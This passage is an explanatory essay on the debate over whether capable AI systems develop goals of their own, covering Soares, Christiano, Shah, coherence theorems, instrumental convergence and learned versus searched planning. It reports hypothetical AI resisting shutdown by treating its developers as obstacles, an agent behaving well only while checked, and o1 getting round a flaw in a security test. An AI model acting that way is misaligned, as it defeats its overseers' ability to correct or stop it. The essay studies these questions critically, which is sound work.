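Soares also claims that, although an AI system may need to pursue *some* target to do well at long tasks, it needn't be the target that training rewarded or the one the user asked for. He says he gives even less argument for this claim than for his first.

Like Hubinger and colleagues, he takes his evidence from human evolution. People want a messy collection of things, such as good meals and admiring friends. In the conditions in which humans evolved, pursuing these things led people to have many descendants, so aliens watching early humans might have concluded that they were trying to spread their genes. But humans later invented birth control, because they had wanted the other things all along, and pursuing those happened to spread their genes only while conditions stayed roughly the same.

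Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general reason on the website that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). On a page about why an AI might not pursue what its training rewarded, they imagine training an AI to paint a barn red. The AI might end up with a preference for red barns, but it might instead prefer bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, and you can't tell which one the AI has from its success at painting the barn.

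Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that sperm and egg banks allow some people to have hundreds of offspring, yet people don't queue up to donate. In an online poll, they asked people to imagine paying $1 so that a million children would each be born with one of their chromosomes. Since a person has 46 chromosomes, this is genetically equivalent to having about 21,700 children. Only 51% of more than 1,500 respondents accepted. They advise against taking the poll very seriously, partly because Yudkowsky's Twitter followers aren't a representative sample and partly because the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

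Human evolution is only one case, so it is weak evidence of how often a search process produces something with a different target. The barn example is a better reason to expect this in AI, because it applies whenever several motives would earn the same reward. Unlike evolution, developers can deliberately change the training conditions to tell some of these motives apart. For example, they could reward the AI for painting a barn grey, or leave it to work with nobody watching. Each test rules out some motives, but there may be others that nobody has thought of.

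This second claim also limits the inference from capabilities to goals. The aliens were right that early humans were steering towards something, but they were wrong about what it was, despite having a lot of evidence.

### Intelligence as prediction and steering

The book restates the view as part of an account of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by the work it does, as a physicist might define an engine as anything that turns other forms of energy into motion. That definition covers both a rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel, though they have little in common internally. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they divide the work of intelligence into anticipating what will happen and bringing about particular outcomes.

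Prediction has an objective standard. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that the sky is blue. If you score a forecaster by the probability given to the right answer, then honesty doesn't pay, because announcing 80% earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while announcing 100% earns 0.8. Scoring by the logarithm of that probability fixes this. The expected score for announcing a probability q is

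0.8 log q + 0.2 log(1 − q),

which is highest when q is 0.8. The logarithm also makes scores add up in the same way as bits, so it doesn't matter whether you ask about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other. Since there is only one reality to check against, two minds with the same information will make more and more similar predictions as they improve.

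Steering is different because you can steer well towards any destination. Two generals may be equally skilled while pursuing opposite outcomes. The chess program Stockfish steers the board towards checkmate whatever moves its human opponent makes. A program that was just as good at losing would need much the same understanding of the game. More computing power and data will tend to correct an AI's mistaken predictions, but nothing similar corrects its destination. This is Soares's second claim again, with a reason why the problem would persist as systems became more capable.

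Yudkowsky and Soares support the division with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, the theorem is that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either wastes opportunities by its own standards or behaves as though it had probabilistic beliefs and a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function can be. As a reader noted in the discussion of Soares's post, if you only look at behaviour, any sequence of actions maximises some utility function, so describing it this way predicts nothing. The thirty coin flips raised the same difficulty. The theorem therefore can't show that a particular AI system has a goal in any interesting sense. That depends on evidence of repeated success against varied obstacles, with a target simple enough to name beforehand.

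The division also doesn't mean that developers could build an AI that is superhumanly good at prediction and never steers. Predicting a physical system may require new theories, and testing these may require experiments. If you find halfway through building the apparatus that you need stronger magnets, you have to change your plan and carry on. Even thinking clearly about a hard question involves choosing what to think about next.

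### From thermostats to planners

In *Learning to Want*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, anticipating obstacles and adapting to them, whether or not it has anything like human feelings. Their example in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* is Deep Blue, which could behave as though it wanted to win without enjoying chess or hoping to prove itself. A human player who lost all such motives would play much worse, but Deep Blue never needed them. For the same reason, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that AIs will turn on humanity out of resentment at working without pay, although they do expect AIs to be dangerous.

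*The Road to Wanting* traces how this kind of behaviour might develop gradually. A rock that rolls downhill doesn't want to reach the bottom. If it kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines, Yudkowsky and Soares would start to say it did. A thermostat that keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F shows a very simple form of wanting, but it can't predict what its actions will lead to. If its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely without detecting the fault.

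Their next example is the golden digger wasp, which leaves a cricket at the entrance to her burrow and checks inside for problems before dragging it in. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while a wasp was inside. She dragged it back and went in to check again, and he repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp stopped checking after two or three repetitions and took the cricket straight in. The first wasp seems to be following a script, while the second seems to be trying to get the cricket into the burrow. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't tell what was happening in either wasp's brain, and that the second may simply have had a more flexible set of rules.

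They think that evolution favoured animals with more general strategies because these worked against more kinds of obstacle, and that training favours them in AI for similar reasons. A driver who memorises every turn between two places has learned one journey, while a driver who learns the street map of a town with 20 destinations can work out all 380 journeys between them, counting each direction separately. A little planning can be useful long before a mind can plan well in general, so a training process can build up the ability gradually.

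The driver example goes further than Soares's 2023 definition, which left the mechanism open. It gives a reason to expect that a system will combine a model of the world with a search for actions that lead to good results. That reason is plausible where a system faces far more situations than it can memorise. But a large neural network can store an enormous number of patterns, and researchers have to look inside it to find out how much it plans.

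Yudkowsky and Soares are also unsure which tasks require much drive. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?* they say that a few simple drug discoveries might be enough to cure Alzheimer's disease, in which case an AI with good intuitions about drugs could perhaps do it without being especially persistent. They think curing cancer is more likely to require a deep understanding of human biology. Curing ageing, it seems to them, needs a dogged and strategic AI that works out what it has to learn and runs its own experiments. So the argument is strongest for achievements well beyond those of today's scientists. But they already see early signs of drive in OpenAI's o1 model, which got around a fault in a computer security test.

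### Shutdown as an obstacle

So far, "wanting" has only described what a system does. If it means only reaching an outcome despite obstacles, the claim that success at long tasks involves wanting is close to true by definition and predicts nothing new. But Soares draws a prediction from it at the end of his post. He imagines an AI that has left training, has become very good at removing obstacles, and is pursuing something nobody intended. If its developers then try to shut it down, he expects it to treat them as another obstacle.

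This view rests on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to take some of the same intermediate steps. One such step is staying switched on, since a system that is off can do little to reach its goal. A system that already deals with power cuts and lost passwords in the course of its work might treat an engineer trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

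But for the prediction to hold, a persistent system must also recognise that someone is about to shut it down, have skill at getting round obstacles that extends to this one, and have no stronger reason to let the shutdown go ahead. The chess program wins every game, but it can't recognise a coming shutdown, and its skill doesn't extend beyond the board. If, as Soares also claims, good behaviour in training is compatible with many different targets, some of them may include doing what the developers say, so one can't infer resistance to shutdown from success alone. Soares would probably answer that such targets are a small share of the possibilities, but that is a separate argument about how likely training is to produce each of them.

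In the comments, one reader predicted that AI systems would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without becoming goal-directed across situations in general. Another replied that the whole disagreement was about this general goal-directedness, and that nobody had said how to measure it. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected that a system can be good at working out how to achieve an end without wanting that end.

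Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, reviewed the post when LessWrong's users were choosing the best posts of 2023, and voted strongly against including it. He agreed with its main point. People worried about AI are relieved when language models don't pursue long-term goals by themselves, but investors see this as a defect to be fixed, and to the extent that companies fix it, the relief is misplaced. But Byrnes thought this was already obvious to anyone familiar with the subject. He also complained that the post seemed to argue for doom without mentioning any of the well-known ways things might turn out all right.

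The simplest of these is not to build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own, for instance by keeping people involved at each stage. In *Can we just train AIs to be more passive and docile?*, Yudkowsky and Soares respond to a similar suggestion by saying that passivity conflicts with usefulness, and that when AIs have been a bit lazy, companies have retrained them to push harder. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, companies are building agents on purpose because customers and investors want them. This is good evidence that companies won't choose passive systems if left to themselves, but it doesn't show that they couldn't. Byrnes had already allowed for the economic pressure.

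Another possibility is that an AI wants, in the behaviourist sense, to complete a long task, but its wants are structured so that turning against its developers never looks attractive, even in situations unlike its training. Byrnes thinks this idea is sound in principle but has doubts about whether anyone can make it work.

An AI might also want both to finish its task and to act with integrity. People pursue ambitious projects for years and still refuse to cheat or hurt anyone to complete them, because they also care about behaving decently. If an AI's desire to act with integrity were strong enough, it would prevail whenever the two conflicted. The AI would then work around broken equipment and missing data but stop when its developers told it to. Such a system is consistent with Soares's first claim, since it would still be reliable at long tasks that its developers wanted it to finish.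 His second claim is a stronger objection, because training that aims at integrity might instead produce something that only resembles integrity under the conditions of training.

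## The view that a capable system need have no goal of its own

An AI that stops when its developers tell it to might do so because it values obedience or integrity. Paul Christiano's objection to Soares allows for a simpler possibility, that the system is good at reaching ends but has none of its own. In the comments on Soares's post, he imagines asking a system which action would do most to bring about X, and getting good answers. If the system still pursues X when asked the same question about Y, it has a goal. If it answers just as well about Y, it may only be good at working out which actions lead to which consequences.

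Suppose you connect a language model to email and a web browser and prompt it to arrange a conference. A short program sends the result of each action back to the model, which then suggests the next one. If the first venue is full, the model suggests another, and if a payment fails, it suggests ringing the bank. To an observer, the system would seem to keep returning to its target. But if you change the prompt (the text the model receives) to ask for the conference to be called off, the same model with the same weights will work through the cancellations just as persistently, so on this view the goal was in the prompt rather than in the model.

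The example also suggests an answer to Soares's point that the biologist's work would need an impossibly long list of instructions. Two replies to his argument proposed asking the model again after each surprise. Thirty experiments then take thirty questions, and nobody has to prepare for all 10^30 possible sequences of results. Something must still respond to events as they happen, as Soares says, but between questions it needn't care about the final result.

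One of the two commenters described how developers might train such a system. The AI works on an objective that takes six months, and a person reviews each hour of its work and rates how promising the actions look. Training rewards the AI for work that looks good to the reviewer, and never for the final result. If the AI works round the clock, six months produce more than 4,000 ratings, whereas grading only the outcome produces one. The commenter acknowledged that an AI trained this way might do much worse than one trained on outcomes, but thought it wasn't clear that it would.

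### Whether the whole system wants something

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, replied that language models do want things once someone prompts them suitably and puts them in a program that lets them act. He regards wanting as a spectrum, with the agents of 2023 some way along it and future systems further along. Soares's definition is about what a system does, so it applies whether the target comes from the weights or the prompt.

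It matters where you draw the boundary of the system. Another commenter compared the model to a calculator inside a larger machine. The machine may steer the world towards some outcome, and may need the calculator to do so, but the calculator still only turns sums into answers. In the conference example, the model, the prompt and the surrounding program together want, in the behaviourist sense, the conference to happen, but it doesn't follow that the model alone wants it.

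Christiano said that if this is what "want" means, nobody disagrees that language models can do it. But then the models of 2023 already wanted things, and he couldn't see what Soares meant by saying that they didn't seem to. He also thought that arguments for AI risk need a different kind of wanting. If an AI wants whatever its prompt asks for, people can control what it wants by changing the prompt, but the arguments depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants or to find out by testing it. Christiano accused Soares's side of changing the meaning of "want" halfway through, first counting any system that completes a long task as wanting to complete it, then claiming that a system that wants something will undermine its developers' safety measures.

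Kokotajlo agreed that the case for danger requires wants that people can't see or control, but he didn't want to build that into the definition. He pointed out that Soares had claimed the ability to do long tasks correlates with wanting, not with "hidden uncontrollable wanting". One could first establish that correlation and then discuss whether the wants will be visible. This is a reasonable way to divide the question, but it gives Christiano most of what he was asking for, because the correlation alone is then no reason to expect an AI to resist its developers.

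Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, defended Christiano's position by pointing out that people wrote the prompts and surrounding programs for the agents of the time, and could read the agents' intermediate goals in the models' written reasoning. He compared such a model to an employee who thinks only about today's work and has a manager who cares about the long run. He allowed that the model might have hidden goals, and that the comparison would fail if most of an agent's capability came from reinforcement learning instead of human engineering and the imitation of people. A third participant expected reinforcement learning to become the main source of capability, because anyone who trained their own agents this way would gain a lot of power. General-purpose models are now trained partly with reinforcement learning, so Greenblatt's case is weaker than it was in 2023.

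One commenter noted that people can plan how to destroy the world without wanting to destroy it, for instance because Christiano asked them how it might be done. Another objected that the original question was whether a system can do difficult things without wanting anything at all, and that people who answer Christiano presumably do so to serve some other goal. One reply was that a system can explain how to get round obstacles without getting round the obstacles to giving its explanation. If the connection fails while the system is describing how to rescue a stranded ship, it doesn't look for another way to reach the user.

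Christiano thinks that more powerful AI systems are more likely to want things, and that a system that gets high reward in many different settings is especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably goes with it. But he disagrees with inferring that a system wants things from its ability to do long tasks. He wrote that AI systems were already managing longer and longer tasks, and that someone who expected wanting to come with that ability should have been changing their mind at least a little. He suspected that Soares would still be writing the same kind of post after AI had made research ten times faster.

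### Any behaviour maximises something

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is one of several *coherence arguments*, which are meant to show that a competent agent acts as though it were maximising a utility function. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, is the standard reply. Shah doesn't dispute the theorems, but he argues that their conclusion is true of every possible system and so can't be used to identify which ones have goals.

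To prove this, take any policy whatever. Write h for the history of everything that has happened so far and a for the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step, the maximum, so it maximises U. The co-author of an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out a gap in this argument. Suppose the policy's first action ends the process, for a total of 1, while disobeying once would keep it going for nine more steps. An agent that disobeyed the first time and then followed the policy would score 9. To close the gap, U must give 0 at every step after the agent disobeys. Shah had assumed that the process never ends, in which case he thought either version of U would work.

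Shah applies this to a robot that only twitches, an agent that always picks an action whose name begins with the letter A, and an agent whose response to each possible history was chosen at random in advance. All three maximise a utility function, but none has a goal in any ordinary sense. You can't exploit them either, although coherence arguments would lead you to expect that you could exploit an agent with no consistent goal. The twitching robot, for example, doesn't care about anything you could take from it.

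Shah makes a similar point about the fear that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. A utility function could assign 1 to some complete histories of the universe and 0 to the rest. If it mistakenly assigned 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, it would be slightly wrong, but the only harm would be a stubbed toe. The fear makes sense only for the much narrower class of functions that correspond to what people would normally call goals.

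We can narrow the class by requiring that utility depend only on the state of the world at a given time, and not on how the world got there. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a penny for each improvement. You can trade it a cherry for its apple, a banana for the cherry and the apple for the banana, which leaves it with the apple it started with and three cents less. The agent has made a mistake if it cares only about what it has at the end, but not if it enjoys having traded in a circle.

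A critic of Shah's post answered that training would eliminate tastes like that. Reinforcement learning scores strategies by their later outcomes, so it penalises those that run in circles, and evolution does much the same to animals. The best response was that this argument is good but adds a premise. You need one reason to think that an AI will care about outcomes, and a separate argument about what a competent system that cares about outcomes will do. A fact about training might supply the first, but the coherence theorems don't. Shah agrees, since he thinks people are likely to build goal-directed AI and objects only to the idea that mathematics alone shows a capable system must be goal-directed.

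The twitching robot doesn't keep reaching any outcome that you could have named beforehand, so his argument weakens Soares's case from long tasks less than it weakens arguments that rest on the theorems.

### Simplicity

The same co-author thought that an argument from complexity could defend much of what Shah was criticising. If there are ten possible observations at each step, there are 10^100 histories of 100 steps, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. No physical system could store a separate, randomly chosen action for each history, so its behaviour must have some pattern. The co-author expected that pattern to be closer to caring about states of the world than Shah's examples suggest.

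Shah replied that you could connect a robot's motors to a random number generator. Such a robot fits easily into the physical world and has no goal. The size of the table therefore rules out one strange kind of agent, but not simple systems without goals. A simple rule such as "answer the question in the prompt" might be one of these.

Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019) uses simplicity differently. Fernandez accepts that every object perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to what the object actually causes and 0 to everything else. But he argues that if it's a *good idea* for you to model something as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. This is close to Yudkowsky's condition that referring to goals should make the description of what happened shorter. It excludes the twitching robot because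 "it twitches" is as short as any description of what the robot might want.

Shah had already raised a difficulty for this idea in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018). People tend to explain things by goals when they have no better model, as they once explained rain and wind by gods. Once they learn how the thing works, they can predict it in more detail and usually stop explaining it by goals. His example is OpenAI Five, an AI system that played the video game Dota 2. Someone who knows only that it plays to win will expect it to deal sensibly with whatever an opponent does. Someone who knows that it learned by playing against itself can guess that it has never met certain tricks, such as standing still to turn invisible, and will probably handle them badly. So a system may seem goal-directed only because the observer doesn't know how it works. Showing that the system itself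 is goal-directed requires evidence that the goal predicts its behaviour accurately even in new situations.

### How much goal-directedness useful work requires

Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021) argues against Shah that coherence still pushes systems towards having goals, even if it doesn't prove they have them. A commenter on Shah's post had suggested how this might happen. If part of a system pursues a goal, that part has a reason to get rid of behaviour that wastes resources, and the whole system gradually becomes more single-minded. Shah found this plausible but thought a proof would need assumptions about the rest of the system.

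In a later essay, Grace also doubted how far such pressures go. She questioned whether the goal-directedness that makes AI useful is the kind that would make it dangerous. Businesses may want AI that pursues goals in the loose, limited way that people do, without maximising anything. A firm that buys an AI bookkeeper wants the accounts finished on time, and gains nothing if the system also tries to take control of the bank to guarantee this.

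Shah likewise imagines a person who decides each morning what an AI should do, while the AI plans only as far as that evening. He thinks this arrangement could be extremely powerful without the AI having any long-term goal. He doesn't call it safe, since a powerful system could do a lot of harm in a day. He also admits that goal-directed search is one of the few known ways for AI to find solutions that people would miss, such as AlphaGo's 37th move in one of its games against Lee Sedol.

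His example of planning without a goal is Google Maps, which finds good routes to anywhere you name and does nothing to stop people switching it off. A reviewer of his post thought this proved little, because Google Maps works entirely within a model of the world that people gave it. A generally intelligent system would have to build its own model, and any sufficiently good model would include the fact that money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost everything. The reviewer also thought that having a person carry out the plans would add little safety, because a person who can't understand a plan is just an extension of the AI, and one who can might as well let the AI carry it out.

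The first of these points shows that a planner would *know* that staying switched on is useful, but whether it would act on that knowledge depends on what it is planning for. A planner asked for the fastest way to the airport has no reason to protect a power station, even if it understands power stations perfectly. But if you ask the same planner how to keep a hospital running for ten years, its plan may well include protecting the computers that the planner itself runs on. A planner that takes its goals from its users can therefore produce dangerous plans without having a goal of its own, if its users ask for something ambitious and don't check the details.

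### Fortnow's reply to the book

Lance Fortnow, who studies the theory of computation, responded to Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Computers Don't Want* (2025). He thinks of computers as Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of computation. A Turing machine follows simple instructions to produce an output from its input and memory, and Fortnow sees no place in this for desires. The results can still be enormously complicated. Rice's theorem shows, roughly, that no general method can determine anything interesting about a program's behavior from its code. But Fortnow warns against treating our failure to understand an algorithm as evidence that it wants something. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he regards this as "a property of its training".

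Readers asked whether human brains do anything other than compute. If brains only compute, following low-level instructions must be compatible with having desires, so Fortnow's description of the machine can't show that it has none. One reader also used Rice's theorem against him, arguing that if we can't predict what a program will do by analysing its code, the best way left may be to treat it as having beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the "intentional stance".

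A goal's origin doesn't show that the goal isn't real, either, since people's desires have origins too. Fortnow is more convincing when he complains that the book first proposes reasoning about AI *as though* it had wants, then in later chapters treats it as acting in its own interest. Christiano makes a similar complaint about the two meanings of "want". Fortnow worries more about people misusing AI or trusting it too much, and neither danger requires AI to have goals.

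### A prediction about novels

The reader who predicted that AI would write books with foreshadowing without becoming goal-directed in general also gave probabilities for part of his prediction. He gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that won at least half of their comparisons with random novels from a typical American bookshop. The judges would be people who didn't know which novels were AI-written, or language models that agreed with people at least 70% of the time. If that happened, he was 85% confident that AI systems about as tool-like as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, could write such novels. Together, these estimates imply about a 60% chance that systems that tool-like could do so by that date.

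The deadline has passed, and the evidence on the first part is thin. *AutoFiction* (2026) describes a platform that hosts 41 AI-written books and collects readers' reviews, comments and reading times. Early feedback is mixed, though readers found interesting descriptions and ideas. A critic who had begun reading the results of *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest* thought them "not slop" but not especially good, and added that this is true of much human fiction. According to *AIs can beat human fiction writers*, AI can outdo professionals at flash fiction, at least with undemanding readers, but very short stories take different skills from novels. None of these sources provides the blind comparison with bookshop novels that the reader had in mind. AI can now produce whole books, but it is still unclear whether they are as good as he predicted.

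The second part is harder to judge, because nobody agreed on a measure of how tool-like a system is. The reader who had complained about this thought that finding one would take real scientific progress. The reader who made the prediction thought it would be enough to ask several AI researchers how much each system seemed to want things. He also expected most practical "agency" to come from programs that tell a model to plan, criticise its work and revise it. *AutoFiction* uses such a program to generate its books, so even an excellent novel from it would not show how much of the persistence came from the model.

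Christiano doubted that foreshadowing was a good test in any case. A writer can decide what will happen, note it down, and then add hints while writing the earlier chapters. A model can follow those steps one at a time without wanting any particular ending.

### What happens when the instruction changes

Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two programs that play perfect noughts and crosses. One uses the rules to search through the possible moves, while the other looks up each position in a table. In ordinary games they play identically. If the rule is reversed so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, but the one with the table loses to any moderately competent player. Shah says the searching program looks as though it is trying to win.

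But the first program gets its goal from the rules it is given, so it is also a good example of Christiano's point. A third program might search just as well but have "get three in a row" fixed in its code. After the rule change, it would still skilfully get three in a row, and so lose. You would need a different test to distinguish it from the table, such as the old game on a larger board, for which the table has no entries.

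An AI agent could be like either of the programs that search. Suppose one has spent three weeks selling a company's old furniture, dealing with broken websites and buyers who never turned up. The manager then tells it to give the rest to charity. If it took its goal from the instruction, it should put the same ingenuity into finding charities. If training has fixed a goal of making sales in its weights, it may go on selling, or give the furniture away only while someone is checking. Both kinds of agent would have behaved the same way until the instruction changed, so the manager couldn't have worked out from three weeks of success which kind the company had.

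In practice, the two kinds of agent are harder to tell apart. An agent with no fixed goal might still resist if its original prompt told it to sell everything regardless of later instructions. An agent might also have a fixed goal of doing what its manager currently wants, in which case it would switch to charities at once. In the discussion of another of his posts, Shah called an assistant like this "distinctly less goal-directed", because its goal is whatever someone else's goal is. A commenter there pointed out that such an assistant is hard to get by imitation, because a network trained to copy someone pursuing X will probably keep pursuing X after that person switches to Y, unless it keeps learning or has also learned how the person decides what to pursue.

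If an agent understands a clear new instruction but keeps working against it, and nothing in its prompt explains this, that is good evidence of a goal in the weights. Compliance is weaker evidence that there is no such goal, because an agent with a fixed goal might also comply if it expected to be switched off or retrained for resisting.

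## The view that training did the searching

Both of those agents choose actions to suit a goal, whether it comes from an instruction or from the weights. On a fourth view, a capable system may instead only carry out successful behaviour that a search during training had already found. If so, premise 5 of the argument, that the system itself does the steering when it runs, can be false even though luck doesn't explain the success.

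The usual comparison is with a reflex. If something flies at your face, you blink before you have time to consider ducking instead. Blinking is a good response because evolution already selected among the alternatives. Over a great many generations, animals that shut their eyes in time were more likely to keep their sight, and you inherited their reflex.

### A table that plays perfectly

Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. You can find the best move for every pile size by starting with the smallest. With one, two or three counters left, you take them all. With four left you lose, because any move leaves your opponent with one, two or three. With five, six or seven, you can leave your opponent with four. Continuing up to 21 means checking 60 moves in total, and the results fit in a table with 21 rows.

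A program that moves first and follows this table always wins. If its opponent plays perfectly, and takes one counter whenever every move loses, the program must make six moves to win. Each time, only one of its three legal options keeps the win. A random player would manage this once in 3^6 = 729 games, so the win scores about 9.5 bits. With 101 counters, the table has 101 rows and the win scores about 41 bits. However high the score, the program never compares moves. It counts the pile, finds the row for that number and makes the move listed there.

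A program with no table could search instead. If it followed every line of play to the end, it would go through 223,317 possible games before making its first move from 21 counters. A third kind of program uses the rule "leave a multiple of four". This rule is as short as a program could reasonably be, works for a pile of any size and, like a table, requires no comparisons.

The three programs perform differently when the game changes. With a pile of 1,001 counters, the table has no matching row and the exhaustive search would never finish, but the rule still wins. If players may now take up to four counters, the piles to leave become multiples of five, and only the searching program can adjust, as in Shah's noughts and crosses. But the rule's success with 1,001 counters shows that a system can handle new situations without searching, as long as they share a pattern that training has captured.

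### Selection and control

In Demski's terms, filling in the table is *selection* and playing from it is *control*. A controller gets only one attempt, and each action may change the options that come later. *Control vs Selection* illustrates the difference with two ways of finding a target in space. A heat-seeking missile keeps turning towards the heat, while someone with a teleporter could visit any point, come back and try another.

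The boundary between selection and control isn't always sharp. Suppose you are choosing between slot machines with different, fixed odds. As in selection, your earlier choices don't affect the odds, but *Selection vs Control* treats this as a control problem because you win or lose real money on each pull.

The distinction affects what a score in bits means. With selection, the candidates are explicit, so you can compare the final choice with one drawn at random. A controller takes only one path, so you have to imagine what else might have happened, and choosing a baseline is again difficult. Demski also notes that selection often produces controllers. A robot's controller might come from training in a physics simulation, where thousands of falls do no damage, before the robot takes a real step. Most of the bits in the robot's success would then be due to the simulation.

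Demski nevertheless thinks that Hubinger and colleagues were too quick to restrict the word "optimizer" to systems that search internally. A controller with no inner search could still push the world powerfully in a bad direction and do plenty of harm. It couldn't work out a plan to behave well until nobody could stop it, so the view that training did the searching removes that particular danger.

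### Paying for the search once

Millidge calls a planner that starts a new search for each decision a *direct* optimiser. A learned policy is an *amortised* one, because training spreads the cost of finding good answers over all the later occasions when someone uses them. If training costs C, each learned answer costs a and each direct search costs d, training is worth paying for after more than

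C / (d − a)

uses. If training costs as much as a million searches and a learned answer costs a hundredth of a search, that is about 1.01 million uses. A popular chatbot answers far more questions than that, so its developers have good reason to do as much of the work as they can in advance.

With unlimited computing power, a direct optimiser would find the best solution to the problem, while an amortised one would give the best prediction that its data supports. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that solves a problem nobody has yet solved. The training data contains people's speculation about the solution but no such book, so a better model will produce more convincing speculation. This limit applies most strongly to models that learn only by imitation, since reinforcement learning can also reward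 solutions that nobody has written down.

People seem to use both methods. According to research Millidge summarises, they rely on learned responses when a task is familiar or they are distracted, and can plan when the task is new and they have energy to spare. He expects advanced AI to be a similar mixture, mostly amortised, though he is very unsure.

### Chess without a table

Chess has about 5 × 10^44 legal positions, so nobody could build the equivalent of the 21-row table. Any system that plays chess well must respond sensibly to positions it has never seen. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2019 that a network trained to play chess well without an attached search program would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

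In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained such a network. They took 10 million games people had played online and used Stockfish, a chess engine that searches, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained networks to predict the estimates from the position and the move alone. To play, a short program runs the network on each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning.

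The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so the network can't simply have remembered them. If its 270 million weights were a lookup table, each weight would have to cover more than 10^36 positions.

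This is very good evidence that a network can learn through training much of what a search finds, in this case a search that Stockfish carried out beforehand. But the surrounding program still compares about 30 legal moves each turn, which is a search one move deep. Ruoss and colleagues also tried networks that output a move directly, without comparing moves. In a test with smaller networks, these solved 65.7% of puzzles, against 83.3% for networks that scored each move, though this seems to be largely because the direct networks had less training data.

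Search during the game still helps a lot. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the move-choosing network of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught chess program, was rated 1777 on its own and 2470 with 400 simulations per move. On the usual interpretation of chess ratings, the version with search would take about 98% of the points in a match between them. The 270-million-weight network was also rated well below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data, 2299 to 2711.

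The network's most revealing weakness appeared when it was winning easily. If several moves all had a predicted chance of winning close to 100%, the predictions gave no basis for choosing the quickest. The network might start on one way of forcing checkmate, switch to another on the next move, and sometimes end up with a draw. Its only input was the current position, so it had no record of which checkmate it had been pursuing. Ruoss and colleagues had to use Stockfish to choose a move in these cases. The network had learned to judge positions extremely well but not to see a plan through, which Soares thinks long tasks require.

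None of this proves that the network doesn't search internally. Each layer could in principle look one step ahead. Ruoss and colleagues found that adding layers helped up to about 16, but 32 were no better. This is slight evidence against a search that deepens with every extra layer, but they kept the total number of weights fixed, so the deeper networks were also narrower. Settling the question requires examining the network's internal calculations.

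### Does gradient descent favour search?

The main theoretical reason to expect inner search is that it makes programs shorter. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training a system on one long, complicated maze. A general method for solving mazes would be shorter than a list of every turn. If training favors short programs, it may produce the general method even though the system only has to solve one maze.

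Hubinger and colleagues also have a simple model of when search is worthwhile. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimisation power, and the system will face N situations that each need a completely different response. Building a system that can do x bits of searching for itself uses up f(x) of the P bits. Training spreads the remainder over all N situations, but the system can apply its own search in full to whichever one it is facing. The total for each situation is therefore

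(P − f(x)) / N + x.

Suppose P is a million bits and each bit of inner search takes 10,000 of them to build. With 100 situations, training alone can give each one 10,000 bits, and building in ten bits of search would reduce the total for each situation to 9,010. With a million situations, training alone gives each one a single bit, and the same ten bits of search raise the total to 10.9. With these figures, building in search raises the total only when there are more than 10,000 situations.

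The model's weak point is its assumption that every situation needs a completely different response, a kind of simplification that Hubinger and colleagues themselves call questionable. In the counters game, every pile size is a different situation, but one rule covers them all. Chess positions also have much in common. The important number is how many situations are left over once training has found the patterns they share, and nobody knows how to count those for a task like running a business.

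*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) argues against the preference for short programs. A program's length doesn't reflect how long it takes to run. The shortest program for sorting a pack of cards is probably one that shuffles the pack until it is in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten cards. Human programmers like short programs because they are easy to write and check, and because programmers' time costs more than a computer's.

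A network's layout fixes how many steps a pass has and how much it can calculate in each, perhaps 50 steps of 100 million multiplications. Gradient descent looks for the weights that make the best use of this computation. If the network uses part of it to generate and reject bad moves, less is left for recognising good ones, so a large collection of rules of thumb may do better than a search. Hubinger and colleagues had already accepted part of this argument, since they expected a penalty on running time to lead training to work out the rules of thumb beforehand.

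Training may also be unable to build a search algorithm in small steps. Gradient descent only makes changes that help immediately, and half a search algorithm may be no use, whereas a rule of thumb that is half right usually helps a little.

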